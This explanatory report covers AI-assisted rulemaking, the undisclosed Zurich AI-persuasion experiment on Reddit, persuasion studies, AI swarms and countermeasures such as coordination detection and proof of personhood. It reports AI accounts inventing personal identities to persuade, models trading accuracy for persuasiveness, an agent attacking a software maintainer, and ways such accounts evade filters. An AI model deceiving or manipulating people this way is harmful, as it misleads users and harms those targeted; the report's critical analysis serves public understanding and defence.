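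The legal risk comes from what a summary leaves out, because an agency has to respond to a significant point even if only one person makes it. Suppose five of the 164,654 comments on the grant rules raised such a point and the software missed them all. A random sample of 1,000 comments would have about a 3% chance of including any of the five. Random audits measure common errors well, but they are unlikely to find rare comments that matter. Staff would do better to search for these deliberately, for example by reading every comment that cites data or that the software could not classify.

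Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies produce with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that such decisions will be harder to explain and defend. The risk seems greatest if the same system both summarises the comments and drafts the reply, because an official who reads only its output would have no independent way to notice a missing objection. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping a record that links each point in the summary to the original comments, so that a judge or a commenter could check what happened to an argument. In October 2026 ACUS asked for advice on how agencies should process comments, through a public consultation that is still open.

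## AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

Members of an online forum usually know one another only by username, so they have little more than the comment itself to go on when judging whether someone is who they claim to be. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members, to test whether AI could change people's minds. They told neither the members nor the moderators, although the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments. The experiment became known only because the researchers reported it.

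### How the experiment worked

On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. Their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they circulated without their names, describes the procedure:

1. An AI model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
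2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw a profile of the person who wrote it. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
3. For the profiles, another model read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
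4. The models wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told it not to worry about privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

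The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The check for harmful content did not stop them from inventing identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documents one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third an employee of a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. That figure is approximate because an AI model classified the comments and Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of its work.

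### Why the comparison with people was weak

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human average | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. However, the human average includes every direct reply to a post, even careless ones, while each AI reply was chosen through a tournament. The same draft makes a fairer comparison with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than about 99% of these members, and better than 98% of those with a long record of earning deltas. But the members in this comparison had answered different posts in a different year.

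The researchers also discarded posts that people later deleted, which reduced their sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI replies to the remaining posts earned about 70 deltas. If the replies to the deleted posts had earned none, the overall rate would have been 6.6% instead of nearly 15%. Even 6.6% is more than twice the human average, so the AI replies probably persuaded more often than typical human replies, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

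Lying is a bigger problem for the comparison. An honest person arguing about sexual violence can draw only on her own experience, whereas the models could invent whatever personal experience best suited each argument. No condition required them to be truthful about themselves, so the results cannot separate skill at arguing from the effect of false testimony. A delta also records only that someone was willing to say publicly that their view had changed, not whether the change lasted. Some forum members pointed out that the accounts awarding deltas might also have been bots.

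The personal profiles, which were the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference. The personalised and generic rates differ by one percentage point, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

### Disclosure by the researchers

According to the researchers' draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, as "part of a disclosure step" (quoted in Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand.

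Reddit's software caught some of the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a reworded copy of 404 Media's article, reports the researchers' statement that spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of their 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account owners. That would leave 13 accounts, the number heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives for the whole experiment. Lee also said that Reddit had detected "many of these fake accounts", according to Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects without telling*.

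The filters therefore blocked individual accounts automatically, but nobody seems to have asked what those accounts had in common or who ran them, and the researchers kept using the others. The moderators had four months, far longer than reviewers had in most of the other cases, but the extra time did not help because they could see nothing that distinguished an invented survivor from a real one. A propagandist would not have written to the moderators afterwards, as the researchers did, so the lack of other known cases is weak evidence that there have been few.

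### What the university and Reddit did

Before the project began, the university's ethics committee considered it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review’*.

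The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but replied that it had no power over publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch describes this exchange in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

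Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. It later refined its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a data protection official was concerned about the profiling but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

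The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that the study would have been impossible if people had known about it. This is a reasonable argument for not warning each person before a debate, but not for bypassing the moderators, who say they have helped more than a dozen research teams. The moderators might well have refused. The researchers could instead have tested models on a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had done, though that would not have shown how real people would respond.

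Some accountability followed because the researchers had identified themselves to the moderators. The moderators knew whom to complain about, and the university could issue a warning, although neither the moderators nor the university publicly named the researchers.

### Controlled studies of AI persuasion

Much larger experiments have measured AI persuasion with people who agreed to take part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

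In a typical condition, the conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, the team checked again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The Zurich accounts rarely posted more than once in a thread, so accounts that kept replying might persuade more people.

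Personalisation added less than half a point, which fits the Zurich result. Information mattered more, and the most effective instruction told the model to fill the conversation with it, but the models that did this best also became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o received that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

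The errors appear to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the team told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A campaign could therefore be very effective with mostly true claims, and fact-checkers might not weaken it much by correcting the false ones.

These methods do not require a large AI company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. This raised a small downloadable model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules for the leading companies would not cover someone who used this technique on their own computer.

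A second study found smaller effects on support for candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland also found that models made more inaccurate claims when they promoted right-leaning candidates.

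These figures may not apply to an online forum. In the study of candidates, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Forum members can scroll past a long argument, which would reduce the effect, but they may trust someone they believe is human more than an account they know is AI. Of the three studies, only the Zurich experiment tested concealed AI, and its comparison with people is too weak to show how much the concealment mattered. All three used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

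### AI swarms

Many AI accounts acting together can make an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in January, warns of this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt as people react. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The Max Planck Society, which employs one of the paper's 22 authors, calls the main danger "synthetic consensus" in its summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. People reasonably treat agreement among independent strangers as evidence, and they would not notice that a swarm's accounts are not independent.

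The article forecasts that one operator could run thousands of personas, but doesn't say how many are needed to fake agreement. That depends on the size of the discussion. If 60 people are evenly divided, adding 30 fake accounts to one side creates an apparent two-thirds majority. Among 6,000 people, it would take 3,000 fake accounts. The Zurich team had enough accounts to do this in the 60-person discussion, but spread them across more than 1,500 threads.

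Parts of the threat already exist. Language models write persuasive text, AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and TikTok removed a network of more than 27,000 fake accounts aimed at Romania. Nobody has yet documented the complete swarm that the article describes, in which thousands of agents coordinate themselves, test millions of variations of a message and gradually change a community's norms. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

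The article also cites evidence that large operations can have little effect. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. According to the article, AI could run such campaigns faster and at lower cost than people can. That is plausible, but cheaper posts do not by themselves reach a wider audience. A swarm would have to join conversations that people were already having, as the Zurich accounts did.

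### Detecting unlikely coordination

The article's first proposal is that platforms continuously monitor accounts for coordination too close to be chance, with public audits of the results. Platforms would examine how accounts behave rather than whether their claims are true, so they would not have to settle political disputes.

Suppose a forum has 200 threads a week and each account comments in ten of them. Two accounts that chose at random would share half a thread on average, and the chance of sharing six or more is about one in two million. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so around 25 pairs would overlap this much by luck. Real people also don't choose at random, since two cycling enthusiasts will keep meeting in threads about cycling. A detector therefore needs other signals besides shared threads, such as timing and wording, and a match should be investigated before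 anyone draws a conclusion from it.

This test would have missed the Zurich accounts because they hardly ever appeared in the same thread. They left other patterns, though. For example, half of the archived comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and one program set all the delays. An investigator who already suspected a link could have used these patterns, but a careful operator could easily vary them. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection is an arms race, and aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, not impossible. They also acknowledge that a genuine protest movement can look coordinated because its members do coordinate.

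They also propose that companies promptly disclose when an account is flagged for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, with a way to correct mistakes. This would have been more useful in the Zurich case. If Reddit had told the moderators about the 21 accounts its filters had blocked, the moderators could have compared the comments and perhaps found the other 13.

### An observatory, and less money for fake engagement

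Platforms see only their own accounts, and they may not want to disclose how many are fake. The article therefore proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could base penalties on those reports, but the network would not punish anyone itself, which should make it easier to set up and harder for a government to misuse. It would depend on data from platforms, however, and researchers in Europe have struggled to get such data even where the law entitles them to it.

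The remaining proposals concern money. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms had spread, discount fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. The audits seem especially important because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which a platform's revenue depends. Governments could enforce these rules by having app stores or advertising markets drop platforms that refused to comply. These measures would hurt companies that sell fake followers and comments, but would do little against a government or political donor willing to pay for influence.

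### Proof of personhood

A platform could also make each participant show that she is a person, without asking for her name. Schroeder and colleagues call for "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, and established cryptographic methods make it possible. One design works as follows:

1. A woman shows an issuer, such as a post office, that she is a real person who has not yet received a credential.
2. Her phone generates a secret number. The issuer signs the number in a disguised form, so it never sees the number itself.
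3. When she joins a forum, her phone proves mathematically that it holds a signed number, without revealing the number or the signature.
4. The phone also combines the number with the forum's name to compute a code. If she tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same code and the forum refuses. Other forums receive different codes, so they cannot match her accounts.

The forum learns that the account belongs to a person who has no other account there. The issuer knows the person's name but cannot tell which account is hers, even if the forum shares its records.

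The credential does not prove that its holder writes her own comments, since she could paste in a chatbot's text. She could also sell or rent the credential, or someone could steal it. In the Zurich experiment, a researcher approved every comment, so each account had a person behind it and the credential would not have exposed any of the false stories. It would have limited the team to one account per member unless they recruited other people. At an invented price of $20 each, renting 3,000 credentials would cost $60,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a campaign as wealthy as the broadband industry's on net neutrality, which spent 70 times as much.

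Such systems also exclude people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of internet users have no identity documents, and that using fingerprints or eye scans instead creates privacy risks. They suggest periodically rechecking credentials to limit hijacking and charging a symbolic fee to deter bots. Even a small fee could keep out some of the people whose views are already heard least.

### Tracing the operator of an AI agent

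An AI agent can also do harm without pretending to be human. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software package for drawing charts, after he rejected code it had submitted. He needed someone who could remove the post, explain what instructions the agent had, and prevent another attack. Labeling the author as AI would not have given him that remedy.

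An agent cannot face consequences, so its target has to find whoever runs it. A company that runs an agent on its own model can search its records, as Anthropic did after its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If someone runs an agent at home under a pseudonym, the target may have nobody to ask. An operator who expects to stay anonymous also has less reason to supervise the agent.

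A website could require every agent's account to have a registered operator, whose name it would release only under a court order. Stockbrokers are similarly responsible for any program they connect to an exchange. The registration rule would apply to agents that act on their own, so a person who posted under a pseudonym would not have to register. Some operators would pass their agents off as people to avoid the rule, but proof of personhood would make that harder.

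### Anonymity and free expression

A register of operators could leak, or a government could demand it. The same record that would help a software volunteer find his attacker could help the police find a dissident whose agent publishes evidence of corruption. Requiring a court order protects the dissident only where courts are independent. Rules requiring everyone to use a real name are worse, since they also threaten activists and whistleblowers who have never used an agent. Schroeder and colleagues make this point too, and warn that governments could use badly designed detection rules to punish platforms selectively.

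Banning all machine-written text from forums would silence people who need AI's help to put their own opinions into words. Requiring them to disclose that help would mostly just lose them some readers. Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough, and propose independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. Their doubt seems justified, because ChangeMyView already had a disclosure rule and the researchers who ran AI accounts there knowingly broke it.

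The liar's dividend applies to people as well as videos. Anyone can dismiss an opponent as a bot, and the opponent cannot easily disprove it without giving up anonymity. On ChangeMyView, this matters most for real survivors of abuse, because the experiment gave other members a reason to doubt them. A personhood credential would let a survivor show that she is human, but not that her story is true. Moderators who asked her for evidence would probably drive her away.
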